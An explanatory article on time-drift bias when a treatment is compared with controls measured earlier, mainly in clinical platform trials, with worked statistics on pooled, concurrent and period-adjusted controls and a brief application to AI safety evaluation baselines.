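# Time-drift bias: comparing interventions with baselines measured at different times

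## Comparing a treatment with controls measured earlier

Time-drift bias is an error in the estimated effect of a treatment. It arises when researchers measure the treated and comparison groups at different times, and something other than the treatment has changed in between. Statisticians know the problem mainly from clinical trials that run for years. It also affects tests of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because developers often compare a new result with a score from months before.

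The Adaptive COVID-19 Treatment Trial (ACTT), which ran in stages from February 2020 to May 2021, is a medical example. Its first stage compared the antiviral drug remdesivir with a placebo. In the second and third stages, remdesivir became the control treatment for newer options. *Temporal improvements in COVID-19 outcomes*, a later analysis of the trial's data, found that patients on remdesivir fared better from stage to stage, although the drug had not changed. Anyone who compared patients on a new treatment in the third stage with remdesivir patients from the first would have credited the new treatment with some of that improvement.

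Suppose a developer finds in March that its chatbot gives harmful answers to 8% of a set of test questions. The developer adds a safety filter, runs the test again in September and finds 5%. Over the summer, the developer also replaced the program that decides which answers count as harmful. The drop of three percentage points could come from the filter, the new scoring program or both, and the developer can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

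### Trials that add treatments along the way

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to groups, called arms. A treatment arm receives the treatment under study, and the control group receives a placebo or the usual care. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, severity of illness and everything else, even things nobody recorded. The textbook chapter *Randomized controlled trials* lists treating both groups at the same time as a key feature of the design, and suggests "randomized concurrently controlled" as a more accurate name. If hospitals improve their care halfway through such a trial, patients in both groups benefit, and the difference between the groups should change little.

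A platform trial is a randomised trial that compares at least one intervention with a control and can add or remove interventions under rules fixed in a master protocol (Mahar, Webb and colleagues, 2025, *Platform trials*). The arms usually share one control group, so investigators can test a new drug without setting up a new trial and recruiting a new placebo group. One large platform, the pneumonia trial REMAP-CAP, had included 66 interventions and about 14,000 patients by 2025.

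Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, study the smallest version of the design that still shows the difficulty. The trial opens with arm 1 and a control group, and some time later the investigators add arm 2. The addition splits the trial into two periods, a period being a stretch during which the available arms and the allocation ratios stay the same. With invented group sizes, enrolment looks like this:

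| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 100 patients | 100 patients |
| Arm 1 | 100 patients | 100 patients |
| Arm 2 | not yet open | 100 patients |

The 100 control patients of period 2 are concurrent controls for arm 2, because they enrolled while arm 2 was open and could have been randomized to it. The 100 control patients of period 1 are non-concurrent controls for arm 2, because they enrolled before the trial offered that treatment. D'Alessandro, Adhikari and Santacatterina (2026), in *Causal Survival Analysis in Platform Trials with Non-Concurrent Controls*, define the two groups by whether a patient could have been assigned to the arm. *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials* explains that the same control patient can be concurrent for one arm and non-concurrent for an arm that joins later.

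### What earlier controls save

Including the period 1 controls makes the comparison more precise. With concurrent controls only, the investigators compare 100 patients on arm 2 with 100 on control. If individual outcomes have variance σ², the difference between the two averages has variance σ²/100 + σ²/100. Adding the earlier controls doubles the control group and lowers the variance by a quarter, to σ²/100 + σ²/200. The standard error, the usual measure of a result's imprecision, falls by about 13%. To get the same precision from new patients, the investigators would have to put another 100 people on placebo.

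That matters a lot when patients are scarce or the trial is burdensome for them. *Stratified Randomization Incorporating Historical Control Data* (2026) names rare diseases and childhood cancers as areas where recruiting enough patients may be infeasible. Bofill Roig and colleagues give the example of non-alcoholic steatohepatitis, a fatty liver disease, where a trial needs a liver biopsy from every patient at the start and another at the end.

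Hardy, Harris and colleagues (2026) estimated the savings in *Evaluating the efficiency of platform trials relative to stand-alone trials*. They simulated trials of four new antibiotics for severe drug-resistant infections, with one drug entering every six months and 60 patients in each drug arm. The figures for the two platform designs and the duration of the separate trials are medians over 10,000 simulated trials with equal allocation.

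| Design | All patients | Control patients | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate trials | 480 | 240 | 32 |
| Platform trial, concurrent controls only | 427 | 186 | 22 |
| Platform trial, non-concurrent controls allowed | 300 | 60 | 20 |

Most of the time saved comes from running a platform trial, whichever controls it uses. Including earlier controls mainly reduces the number of patients needed, because 60 people on standard treatment are enough for all four comparisons, while the concurrent design needs 186. But Hardy and colleagues gave every control patient a 41% chance of dying within 28 days, whatever the month of enrolment, so their figures show the benefit of non-concurrent controls only when the risk of death stays constant. If that risk had changed during the trial, the design that needs the fewest patients would also have been the most exposed to bias.

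### From historical controls to platform trials

Researchers argued over the use of earlier controls long before platform trials existed. In the 1970s many studies of new treatments had no randomised control group, and some cancer researchers held that carefully selected past patients could take its place. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed a compromise in which a study keeps a randomised control group and adds to it the control patients from an earlier trial. His paper raised five questions, which *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* (Bennett, White and colleagues, 2021) still uses to organise the subject. The questions are which historical data are relevant, how many extra patients those data are worth, how to judge whether old and new controls agree, how large the new study must be, and how to combine the two sets of data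 in the analysis.

To the question of relevance Pocock gave six conditions, which Harton, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting*, reproduce. In paraphrase:

1. The earlier patients received a precisely defined standard treatment, identical to that of the randomised controls.
2. They took part in a recent clinical study with the same eligibility rules.
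3. Both studies evaluated treatment by the same methods.
4. The important patient characteristics have similar distributions in the two studies.
5. The same organisation ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators.
6. Nothing else gives reason to expect different results in the two control groups.

Later researchers have often applied these conditions to studies with no randomised controls. Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* that Pocock meant the conditions only for supplementing a randomised group.

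An investigator can check most of the list against protocols and patient records. The requirement that there be no other reason to expect different results is harder to check, because it covers anything the investigator has not thought of, which can easily include drift. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy*, a 1978 critique, made a similar objection to historical controls in general. It argued that using them almost presupposes knowing everything that determines a patient's response, when researchers were still discovering new prognostic factors.

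In *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (1976), Peto and Pike wrote that historical controls may be enough to show that a new treatment works if it cures almost everyone who would previously have died. Jahanshahi and colleagues describe a modern example. Without treatment, infants with one form of spinal muscular atrophy die or need permanent ventilation by the age of two. In the evidence for the gene therapy Zolgensma, which US regulators approved in 2019, 90% of treated infants were alive without ventilation, against 25% in records of 23 untreated patients. Drift is unlikely to produce a gap of 65 percentage points in a disease with so predictable a course. Most treatments have far smaller effects, and a modest change in background conditions can seriously distort estimates of those.

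Platform trials raised the question again in a new form. *New clinical trial design in precision medicine* names STAMPEDE, in advanced prostate cancer, as the first of them. I-SPY 2, an early platform in breast cancer, tested 23 experimental therapies and used its earlier controls with a statistical adjustment for drift (*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, 2026). The pandemic then led to many new platforms. A systematic review by Griessbach, Schönenberger and colleagues (2024), *Characteristics, Progression, and Output of Randomized Platform Trials*, found 127 registered by July 2022. Of these, 58% had added at least one arm and 73% used a common control group, so the choice between concurrent and non-concurrent controls arises in many of them.

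Non-concurrent controls are a better comparison group than the historical controls Pocock had in mind. Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues (2023), in *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, class them as internal controls because they belong to the same randomised trial as the patients on the new treatment. Historical controls are external and come from another study or from medical records. A shared protocol normally means the same eligibility rules, the same definition of the outcome and many of the same hospitals, which covers much of Pocock's list. Recruitment is also continuous, with no gap of several years between separate studies, and patients who enrol close together in time tend to resemble each other. *Robust and Data-Adaptive Integration of Nonconcurrent Data in Platform Trials* (2026) uses this regularity to model drift. Patients from period 1 are still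 not interchangeable with patients from period 2, and the background can change considerably when a platform stays open for years.

### What changes during a trial

The most familiar source of drift is a change in the mix of patients, as when new hospitals join and bring in a different population, or doctors begin to refer milder cases. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, describe two changes with opposite effects. Better screening finds a disease earlier, so the average patient has a better outlook. A new treatment for the early stage of a disease means that the patients who still progress are those with the most severe forms. Investigators therefore cannot assume that outcomes in the control group improve with time.

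Standard care also changes over time. Control patients in most trials receive whatever their hospital currently considers good practice, and supportive care tends to improve even when the named treatment stays the same. In ACTT, a different mix of patients accounted for the better outcomes in the second stage compared with the first. The third stage brought a further improvement that remained after the analysts adjusted for detailed patient data, and they attributed it to better standard care. They concluded that platform trials in fast-changing fields should leave out non-concurrent controls.

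Some drift comes from changes in the disease or the time of year. Respiratory illness varies with the season, an epidemic can change who falls ill and how well hospitals cope, and bacteria and viruses evolve, sometimes becoming resistant to treatment.

Measurements can also change while the patients stay the same. Laboratory tests become more sensitive, and committees revise the definitions of a response or a side effect. For the liver disease trial that needs two biopsies, Bofill Roig and colleagues list variability in assessing the outcome among the possible causes of a time trend. If pathologists began reading the samples more or less strictly, the patients' livers would appear to have changed.

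A less obvious source of drift is what patients expect from the available arms. The 2022 paper by Bofill Roig and colleagues illustrates this with a hypothetical platform trial in major depression, where the outcome is the change in a symptom rating over six weeks. Such ratings rely on interviews and patients' own reports, and patients on placebo often improve considerably. Suppose patients are allocated equally among the arms and do not know which one they are in. In period 1, a patient has an even chance of receiving placebo. Once arm 2 opens, the chance drops to one in three, and if the new drug has a promising reputation, patients' hopes may rise further. Placebo patients in period 2 could then report more improvement than those in period 1. Adding the arm under evaluation would itself cause this drift, even if the patient population and medical care stayed the same.

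### The same comparison in AI safety

AI developers have their own terms for these comparisons. In an evaluation, a developer or outside tester gives an AI system a set of questions or tasks and scores what it does. There are often thousands of outputs, so a grader usually scores them. The grader is a classifier or another language model that marks each output as, for instance, harmful or harmless. A mitigation is a change meant to reduce an unwanted behaviour, such as a filter on the system's answers or additional training. The baseline is the measurement without the intervention, and developers judge a mitigation or a new model against it. They publish many of these results in a system card, a report released with a model.

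In clinical trial terms, the system with the mitigation is the treatment arm and the baseline is the control group. A baseline copied from last year's system card resembles a historical control. The developer may since have changed the grader, the test questions or its public model, and users may have changed what they ask the model. If AI developers have kept the old model and the old test, they can often run both again today, an advantage over medical researchers, who cannot rerun a past control group.

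## How a drifting baseline produces a false effect

The two-period platform trial described above, in which arm 2 opens at the start of period 2, shows where the bias comes from. Suppose 40% of control patients respond to standard treatment in period 1 and 50% in period 2, perhaps because supportive care has improved. Suppose also that the drug in arm 2 is no better than standard treatment, so its patients respond at the same 50% rate as the controls who enrol alongside them. If each period has 100 control patients, 90 of the 200 respond, or 45%. An investigator who pools all the controls therefore compares 50% with 45%, and the drug appears five percentage points better than the control.

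### The size of the bias

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let the average outcome in the control group be m in period 1 and m + d in period 2, so that d is the drift. Let e be the true effect of the new treatment. Everyone on the new treatment enrols in period 2, so their average outcome is m + d + e. If a share q of the pooled controls comes from period 1, the pooled control average is

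qm + (1 − q)(m + d) = m + (1 − q)d.

Subtracting this from the average on the new treatment leaves e + qd. The first term is the effect the investigators want to measure, and the second is the time-drift bias. In the example, q is one half and d is 10 points, so the bias is 5 points.

Investigators know q, the share of controls who enrolled before the arm opened, exactly from enrolment dates, but they have to estimate the drift, d, by comparing earlier controls with later ones. With 100 patients in each group, an observed rise of 10 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 24 points, and a standard test would miss a true drift of that size about 70% of the time. The later an arm joins, the higher q is, so the arms with the most to gain from earlier controls are also the most exposed to drift. If 300 controls enrol before the arm opens and 100 afterwards, q is 75% and a drift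 of 10 points produces a bias of 7.5 points.

Recruiting more patients shrinks the standard error but leaves the bias at qd. This affects the type I error rate, the probability of declaring an effect when there is none. The table shows the results of applying a common test to the useless drug. The test declares a benefit when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so without drift it would wrongly declare one 2.5% of the time.

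| Patients per group in each period | Standard error | Bias | Type I error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.1 points | 5 points | 13% |
| 400 | 3.1 points | 5 points | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 5 points | 73% |
| 4,000 | 1.0 point | 5 points | over 99% |

With enough patients, the trial is almost certain to declare that the useless drug works.

Drift in the other direction hides real benefits. If the control response rate falls from 50% to 40%, the pooled control rate is again 45%. A drug that raises the response rate by five points, from 40% to 45%, then appears to have no effect.

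The same trend can make one treatment in a trial look better than it is and another look worse. Marschner and Schou (2022), in *Analysis of adaptive platform trials using a network approach*, simulated a four-stage platform in which the control group's risk of a bad outcome fell from 50% in the first stage to 40%, 30% and finally 20%. One treatment halved the risk and was open only in the last two stages. With equal group sizes, its patients would have an average risk of 12.5%, against 35% for the controls of all four stages, so a comparison that ignored time would show a 64% reduction instead of the true 50%. A treatment with no effect that was open only in the second stage would look harmful, at 40% against the same 35%, because the pooled controls include many later patients at lower risk. Marschner and Schou found substantial bias in the unadjusted estimates from their simulated trials.

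### Simulations of pooled and concurrent controls

In *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials*, Lee and Wason studied the effect of much smaller trends. Each simulated trial began with one treatment and a control group, and a second treatment joined after a quarter, half or three-quarters of the control patients had enrolled. The control group had 550 patients in all, which gave the first comparison 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit of 0.15 standard deviations, at a type I error rate of 5%.

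They then added drift in one of two shapes. A linear trend raised outcomes gradually from the first patient to the last, and a step trend raised them all at once when the new arm opened. The total rise was between 2% and 8% of a standard deviation. For a response rate near 50%, the largest rise is only four percentage points. The scenarios also varied in the size and starting point of the new arm, and they ran each one 100,000 times. The table gives the largest bias they found for the new treatment, in standard deviations, with the median across scenarios in brackets.

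| Total drift | Pooled controls, linear trend | Pooled controls, step trend | Concurrent controls only, either trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.007 (0.005) | 0.015 (0.010) | 0 (0) |
| 4% | 0.015 (0.010) | 0.030 (0.020) | 0 (0) |
| 6% | 0.022 (0.015) | 0.045 (0.030) | 0 (0) |
| 8% | 0.030 (0.020) | 0.060 (0.040) | 0 (0) |

The step-trend results match the formula. The largest bias, 0.060, is a drift of 0.08 multiplied by 0.75, the share of controls who enrolled before the arm opened. It amounts to 40% of the benefit the trial was meant to detect. A linear trend produces half as much bias, because the bias depends on the difference between the average control patient before the arm opened and the average one afterwards. The midpoints of the two stages are always half a trial apart, so the two averages differ by only half of the total rise.

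The consequences for error rates and power follow from the same design. Take a new arm of 550 patients that joins after three-quarters of the controls have enrolled, and a step trend of 8% of a standard deviation. The standard formula for comparing two averages gives these values:

| Drift | Pooled: type I error | Pooled: power | Concurrent only: type I error | Concurrent only: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
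| None | 5% | 80% | 5% | 47% |
| Outcomes improve | 26% | 97% | 5% | 47% |
| Outcomes worsen | 0.4% | 44% | 5% | 47% |

Lee and Wason's simulations gave results in the same directions. When outcomes improved over time, the pooled analysis had an inflated type I error rate and inflated power, while the concurrent-only analysis was unaffected. False positives were more frequent when the new arm was larger, because the standard error shrank while the bias stayed the same. The extra power came from overestimating the benefit, so it was not a real gain. Lee and Wason point out that anyone who used the estimate to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost would overvalue the treatment.

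Power is low in the last column because that analysis leaves out three-quarters of the controls, which makes the choice difficult. Lee and Wason found that pooling left the error rates essentially unchanged only when the trend was below about 0.5% of a standard deviation. For a response rate near 50%, that is a quarter of a percentage point, far less than any trial of this size could detect. They advise against using non-concurrent controls when error rates must be strictly controlled, and recommend planning the size of large confirmatory trials as if only concurrent controls will be available.

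They also found that the pooled estimate can be closer to the truth on average when drift is small, because its lower variance more than makes up for the bias. In the example with 100 patients per group and response rates near 50%, pooling gives the smaller mean squared error if drift is below about 7 points. With 1,000 patients per group, the limit falls to about 2 points. Pooling is therefore easier to defend in a small exploratory trial than in a large one that will decide whether a drug reaches the market.

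### When the allocation ratio changes

The first treatment in Lee and Wason's simulations showed no bias under any trend, although it ran through both stages. The trial assigned equal numbers of patients to that treatment and the control group in each stage, so both had the same mix of early and late patients. Viele (2023) explains in *Time Trends in Clinical Trials (related to 2023 ASA Biopharm panel)* that if the allocation ratio stays constant, time has the same expected effect on outcomes in every arm and cancels out of the difference between them. This holds for a ratio of 2:1 as well as 1:1, provided drift affects the arms equally. If the ratio changes, one arm has a larger share of late patients, and the drift no longer cancels.

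As a result, using only concurrent controls does not always remove the bias. Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients to a useless treatment and 100 to control in period 1. In period 2 it switches to a 3:1 ratio, with 150 patients on the treatment and 50 on control. As before, the response rate is 40% in period 1 and 50% in period 2.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 40 of 100 (40%) | 75 of 150 (50%) | 115 of 250 (46.0%) |
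| Control | 40 of 100 (40%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 65 of 150 (43.3%) |

Every control patient in this example is concurrent, because the treatment was open throughout. The treatment still appears 2.7 points better overall, even though it did no better than control in either period. The bias equals the drift multiplied by the difference between the two groups' shares of early patients. Two-thirds of the controls enrolled in period 1, compared with 40% of the treated patients. That is a difference of 26.7 percentage points, which multiplied by the 10-point drift gives a bias of 2.7 points. The earlier formula, qd, covers the case where no treated patients enrolled in period 1.

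This is closely related to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. A slightly harmful treatment would produce a full reversal. If its response rates were 38% and 48% in the two periods, it would be two points below the control group in each period but above it overall, at 44.0% compared with 43.3%.

Allocation ratios change for ordinary reasons. Doug Altman gave several examples in a 2017 article for the James Lind Library. An insomnia trial changed its ratio from 1:1 to 2:1 because patients were dropping out of one group faster than the other. A trial of the drug preladenant in Parkinson's disease began with three doses and a placebo in equal numbers, then added a higher dose and assigned twice as many patients to it as to each of the other groups. The original doses kept their 1:1 ratio with placebo, but for a fair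 test, the new dose should be compared with the placebo patients who enrolled after it was added. Altman wrote that investigators in many such trials wrongly analyse the whole data set as if the ratio had never changed.

In a platform trial, the most efficient allocation ratio depends on how many arms are open. With one treatment, equal groups give the most precise comparison. With two treatments that start together and share a control group, the usual rule assigns about 41% of patients to control and 29% to each treatment. A platform that followed this rule would change the ratio between arm 1 and control whenever another arm joined or left. Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (*Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints*, 2024) note that earlier work on choosing these ratios pooled concurrent data across periods, which can bias the estimates when outcomes drift.

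The correction is simple when both groups enrolled patients in every period. The analyst calculates the difference between treatment and control within each period and then averages the differences, much as a meta-analysis combines separate trials. In the example, both differences are zero, so the average is too. Bofill Roig and colleagues show that this stratified estimate equals the plain difference when the ratio never changes. Non-concurrent controls are harder because the new treatment has no patients in the earlier period to compare with them. Regression models can remove the bias by using the other arms to estimate the drift, if drift affects all arms equally.

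### Response-adaptive randomisation

Some trials use response-adaptive randomisation, which assigns more of the next patients to the treatment that has done better so far, so that fewer people in the trial get the worse option. Drift can turn this into a feedback loop. Suppose two treatments are equally good and outcomes are improving for everyone. One treatment does better early on by luck, so the trial assigns more of the later patients to it. Those patients would have better outcomes on either treatment, but they raise the average of the one they received and make it look even better. Either treatment could be the lucky one, so the errors may average out over many trials even while false positives become more frequent.

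Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses*, simulated trials of 100 patients in which the success rate started at 30% and rose by up to 24 percentage points. According to a review, *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, when the two treatments were equally good, a rule designed to maximise successes among the trial's own patients had a type I error rate of 5% without drift and almost 25% with the strongest drift. The error rate stayed just above 5% under a rule designed for statistical power, and equal randomisation kept the intended rate throughout.

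The inflation for the vulnerable rules became substantial once the success rate had risen by about 8 percentage points, more than a quarter of the starting rate. Drift may never get that large in a trial that finishes quickly. Villar and colleagues also found that, in trials with several treatments, a version of the patient-focused rule stayed reliable if the control group's share of patients never fell below an equal share.

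Drift also distorted the results for effective treatments. In a trial of 150 patients where the treatment raised the success rate by 40 points, the patient-focused rule had 81% power without drift and 98% with the strongest drift. As with pooled controls, the increase came from overestimating the effect.

Villar and colleagues tried to correct for drift with a randomisation test, which needs no model of the trend. The test keeps the observed outcomes in order, reruns the allocation rule hundreds of times as if the treatments were equivalent, and counts how often a difference as large as the observed one arises. It held the type I error rate close to 5% at every level of drift, but it had only about 60% power.

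### Random error and regression to the mean

Random error is the chance variation between samples from the same population. It favours neither group in the long run and shrinks as the sample grows. A confidence interval indicates its likely size but does not account for drift. With 4,000 patients per group in the first example, the 95% interval for the useless drug would run from about 3 to 7 points, and a reader would take it as precise evidence of a benefit.

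Regression to the mean can produce a false improvement even when nothing changes over time. An extreme measurement tends to be followed by one closer to the average, so when researchers choose a baseline because it was bad, the next measurement tends to look better even without an intervention. A very poor result usually reflects some bad luck as well as a poor underlying condition, and the bad luck tends not to repeat.

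Suppose a symptom score, where higher is worse, averages 20 in some population, and measurements a month apart have a correlation of 0.6. If the average and spread of the scores stay the same, people who first score 30 will average 20 + 0.6 × (30 − 20), or 26, a month later. A clinic that enrolled only these people and gave them a useless treatment would see their average score improve by four points. An AI test set built from the questions a model got wrong on one attempt has the same weakness.

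Enrolling more people with a score of 30 would only measure the four-point fall more precisely. Measuring the whole population again would distinguish regression to the mean from drift, because the average would still be 20 under regression but would move under drift. A second baseline, taken after choosing the patients and before treating them, removes most of the regression to the mean but doesn't protect against later drift. A control group chosen by the same rule and randomised over the same period accounts for both, because they affect its scores in the same way as the treated patients' scores.

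## Adjusting for time with data from the other arms

Leaving out the earlier controls removes time-drift bias but discards data. An analyst can instead estimate the drift and correct for it, but not from the control group alone. Any difference between the earlier and later controls is drift plus chance, so once the analyst subtracts it, the earlier controls provide no further information. The analyst needs another group that was in the trial in both periods, such as arm 1 in the two-period platform trial. If changing conditions raise the response rate on control by 10 points, they may well do the same on arm 1, in which case arm 1's change over time is a second measurement of the drift.

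### The regression model

Lee and Wason tested a regression built on this idea in *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials*, and Bofill Roig and colleagues worked out its properties in their 2022 paper on time trend adjustments. The model has one term for each treatment and one for each period after the first. As before, m is the control average in period 1 and d is the drift. With e₁ and e₂ for the true effects of the two treatments, the expected averages are:

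| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | m | m + d |
| Arm 1 | m + e₁ | m + e₁ + d |
| Arm 2 | not yet open | m + e₂ + d |

The same d appears in all three rows of period 2. This is the equal-trend assumption, that drift shifts the outcomes of all arms by the same amount on the scale of the model. Fitting the model by least squares gives the following estimate of e₂, where each name stands for the average outcome in that group:

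(arm 2 − control in period 2) + r × [(arm 1 − control in period 1) − (arm 1 − control in period 2)]

The first part is the ordinary comparison with concurrent controls. The term in square brackets is the difference between arm 1's leads over control in the two periods. If the equal-trend assumption holds, drift cancels out of each lead, so the two leads should differ only by chance and the bracketed term has an expected value of zero.

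Adding the bracket still helps, because the period 2 controls appear in both parts of the formula. If those patients happen to do badly, arm 2 looks better than it is. Arm 1 looks better too, so its lead over the controls is larger in period 2 than in period 1. The bracket is then negative, which brings the estimate for arm 2 back down.

The same formula can be written as the arm 2 average minus an improved estimate of the control average in period 2, which is

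(1 − r) × control in period 2 + r × [control in period 1 + (arm 1 in period 2 − arm 1 in period 1)].

The bracket now holds the earlier controls' average, brought up to date with the change in arm 1.

To see it with numbers, take the earlier example, in which the true control response rate rises from 40% to 50% and the drug in arm 2 is useless. Suppose arm 1 works, with true rates of 55% and 65%. A trial with 100 patients per group might observe these rates:

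| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 41% | 47% | +6 points |
| Arm 1 | 55% | 65% | +10 points |
| Arm 2 | not yet open | 51% | |

Pooling all the controls gives an average of 44%, so arm 2 appears to have a benefit of 7 points. The concurrent comparison gives 51 − 47, or 4 points. To adjust for time, the analyst adds arm 1's 10-point change to the earlier controls' 41% and gets 51%. The earlier and later participants in the control group and arm 1 form four groups of equal size, so this adjusted figure gets a weight, r, of 0.25. The improved control estimate is 0.75 × 47 + 0.25 × 51, or 48%, which makes the benefit of arm 2 3 points. In another sample the adjustment could move the estimate away from the truth, but over many trials it makes the errors smaller.

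### What the earlier controls are worth

The weight r depends only on the number of patients in each group. Let C₁ and C₂ be the numbers of control patients in the two periods, and A₁ and A₂ the numbers in arm 1. The supplement to the paper by Bofill Roig and colleagues derives

r = (1/C₂) ÷ (1/C₁ + 1/C₂ + 1/A₁ + 1/A₂).

This form comes from combining two independent estimates of the control average in period 2. The direct estimate uses the C₂ patients and has variance σ²/C₂. The updated estimate combines three averages, so its variance is σ²(1/C₁ + 1/A₁ + 1/A₂). Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives the most precise combination, and the updated estimate then has weight r. The combined variance is (1 − r) × σ²/C₂, so r is also the fraction by which the variance falls compared with the direct estimate alone. In the example, the updated estimate has three times the variance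 of the direct one, so it gets a quarter of the weight and lowers the variance by a quarter.

When control and arm 1 have equal numbers in each period, r simplifies to half the non-concurrent share of the controls, so it can't exceed 0.5, however many earlier controls there are. The table applies this to a trial with 100 concurrent controls.

| Earlier controls | r | Concurrent controls that would give the same precision |
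|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 33 | 0.125 | 114 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 133 |
| 300 | 0.375 | 160 |
| 900 | 0.45 | 182 |

After adjustment, 100 earlier controls are worth 33 concurrent ones and 900 are worth 82, whereas simple pooling would count each earlier control as a full patient. The number of arm 1 patients in period 2 sets the limit, because it restricts how precisely the analyst can measure the drift. A larger arm 1 in both periods would raise r. A very large concurrent control group would push r towards zero, because the estimate would already be precise and earlier controls could improve it little.

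The gain in precision for the whole comparison is even smaller, because the adjustment does not reduce the uncertainty in arm 2's own average. With 100 patients in every group, the adjustment reduces the variance of the estimated benefit by 12.5% and its standard error by about 6%, whereas pooling reduces the standard error by 13%.

Bofill Roig and colleagues simulated trials with 125 patients per period in both control and arm 1, 250 patients in arm 2, and a true benefit of 0.25 standard deviations. For that design, the standard formula gives 63% power with concurrent controls only, 71% with the adjustment, and 80% with pooling when there is no drift. The adjustment recovers roughly half of the power lost by not pooling.

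Lee and Wason had described the period-adjusted analysis as equivalent to using only concurrent controls, but their own power curves show a larger benefit. In one design, with 80% of the controls enrolled before arm 2 opened and 1,100 patients in arm 2, an equivalent model had 15 percentage points more power than a plain comparison with concurrent controls. They attributed this to the way the model handles a shared control group. The formula for r accounts for the whole gap, which means the earlier controls were contributing through arm 1. In that design r is 0.4, which raises power from 44% to 59%.

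### Why the trend need not be a step

The model adds the same d to every outcome in period 2, as though conditions changed all at once when arm 2 opened. Real drift is usually more gradual, but the estimate is unbiased for any trend that is the same in all arms. Within a period, randomisation gives every open arm the same expected mix of early and late patients, so a gradual trend raises each arm's average by the same amount. If the control response rate climbed steadily from 35% to 55% over two equally long periods, the averages would be 40% and 50%, and d would only have to account for the 10-point difference between them.

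A model with a straight-line time term doesn't have this protection. In Lee and Wason's simulations, it was almost unbiased when the drift was a straight line. When the drift was a step of 8% of a standard deviation, its bias reached 0.031 standard deviations, about half the bias from pooling. The period model was unbiased in both cases. Bofill Roig and colleagues found that the straight-line model has more power when the drift is a straight line, but investigators rarely know the shape of a trend in advance.

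A valid test also needs a correct standard error, which the shape of the drift can affect if the outcome is continuous, like a symptom score. Drift within a period spreads the outcomes out, so if it is strong in period 2 and absent in period 1, outcomes vary more in period 2. The ordinary linear model, however, uses a single variance for the whole trial. Block randomisation helps by assigning patients in small batches with a fixed number for each arm, which keeps the arms balanced over time.

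Bofill Roig and colleagues simulated trends that began only in period 2, using a test meant to have a 2.5% type I error rate. With a moderate trend of 0.15 standard deviations, the rate stayed at 2.5% whether or not they randomised patients in blocks. With an extreme trend of 5 standard deviations, it rose to 3.3% without blocks. It fell to 0.7% with blocks, because the model then overestimated the uncertainty. A trend that large would be hard to overlook in a real trial, and estimating a separate variance for each period deals with the problem. Binary outcomes, such as response or no response, were unaffected.

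### When the arms drift by different amounts

The equal-trend assumption matters much more than the trend's shape. Suppose the control average changes by d₀ between the periods and the arm 1 average by d₁. The estimate then has a bias of r × (d₀ − d₁). With r = 0.25, if the control response rate rises by 10 points and the arm 1 rate does not change, the bias is 2.5 points, half the bias from pooling. If the arm 1 rate rises more than the control rate, the sign reverses and the new treatment looks worse than it is.

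In the main simulations by Bofill Roig and colleagues, the control average rose by 0.1 standard deviations and the change in arm 1 varied. The type I error rate for arm 2 climbed above 5% when arm 1 lagged far enough behind the control group, and fell below 1% when it drifted much further. The standard formula reproduces the pattern for their design:

| Change in arm 1 | Bias (standard deviations) | Type I error rate | Power |
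|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.1 | +0.050 | 7.2% | 85% |
| None | +0.025 | 4.4% | 79% |
| Rises by 0.1, like control | 0 | 2.5% | 71% |
| Rises by 0.2 | −0.025 | 1.4% | 61% |
| Rises by 0.3 | −0.050 | 0.7% | 52% |

A comparison with concurrent controls has a 2.5% error rate and 63% power in every row, so the adjusted analysis has less power than that comparison once arm 1 drifts twice as much as the control group. Pooling would have an error rate of about 8% here. The adjusted analysis is safer than pooling unless the arms drift in quite different ways, but it lacks the guarantee that comes from comparing patients randomised over the same period.

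With binary outcomes, trends can be equal on one scale and unequal on another. Bofill Roig and colleagues used logistic regression, which works with odds, the probability of responding divided by the probability of not responding. Drift is equal on this scale if it multiplies the odds in every arm by the same factor. When the control response rate rises from 70% to 75%, the odds go from 2.33 to 3. If the treatment in arm 1 is effective, the same factor would take its response rate from 81% to about 84%. If arm 1 instead gains 5 points, like the control group, it reaches 86%. This is more drift than the model allows for, and the test for arm 2 becomes too cautious.

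A harmful arm 1 has the opposite effect, making false positives for arm 2 more common. If its response rate starts at 48%, it would need to rise above 54% to match the drift on the odds scale, but a 5-point gain takes it only to 53%. The type I error rate in that case, roughly calculated, is about 3%, so the choice of scale alone has little effect with a drift of this size. The error rate passed 10% only when the response rate in the harmful arm fell much further behind.

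Whether arms drift alike depends on what is changing. A stricter pathologist who doesn't know which treatment a patient received would probably affect every arm similarly. A new virus variant may not, since one vaccine can lose more protection than another. Bofill Roig and colleagues also mention trials that first enrol patients the investigators already know and later enrol newly diagnosed ones. If a treatment works better in one of these groups, its advantage over control changes as the mix changes. Scales with a maximum score are another problem, because patients who already score near the maximum on an effective treatment have little room to improve.

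Giving arm 1 its own trend removes the bias, but it also removes the entire gain. The original model describes five group averages with four unknowns. A separate trend for arm 1 adds a fifth unknown, so the model can match all five averages exactly. The change in arm 1 then carries no information about the change in the control group, and the earlier controls only determine the starting level m. The estimate for arm 2 is then just its difference from the concurrent controls.

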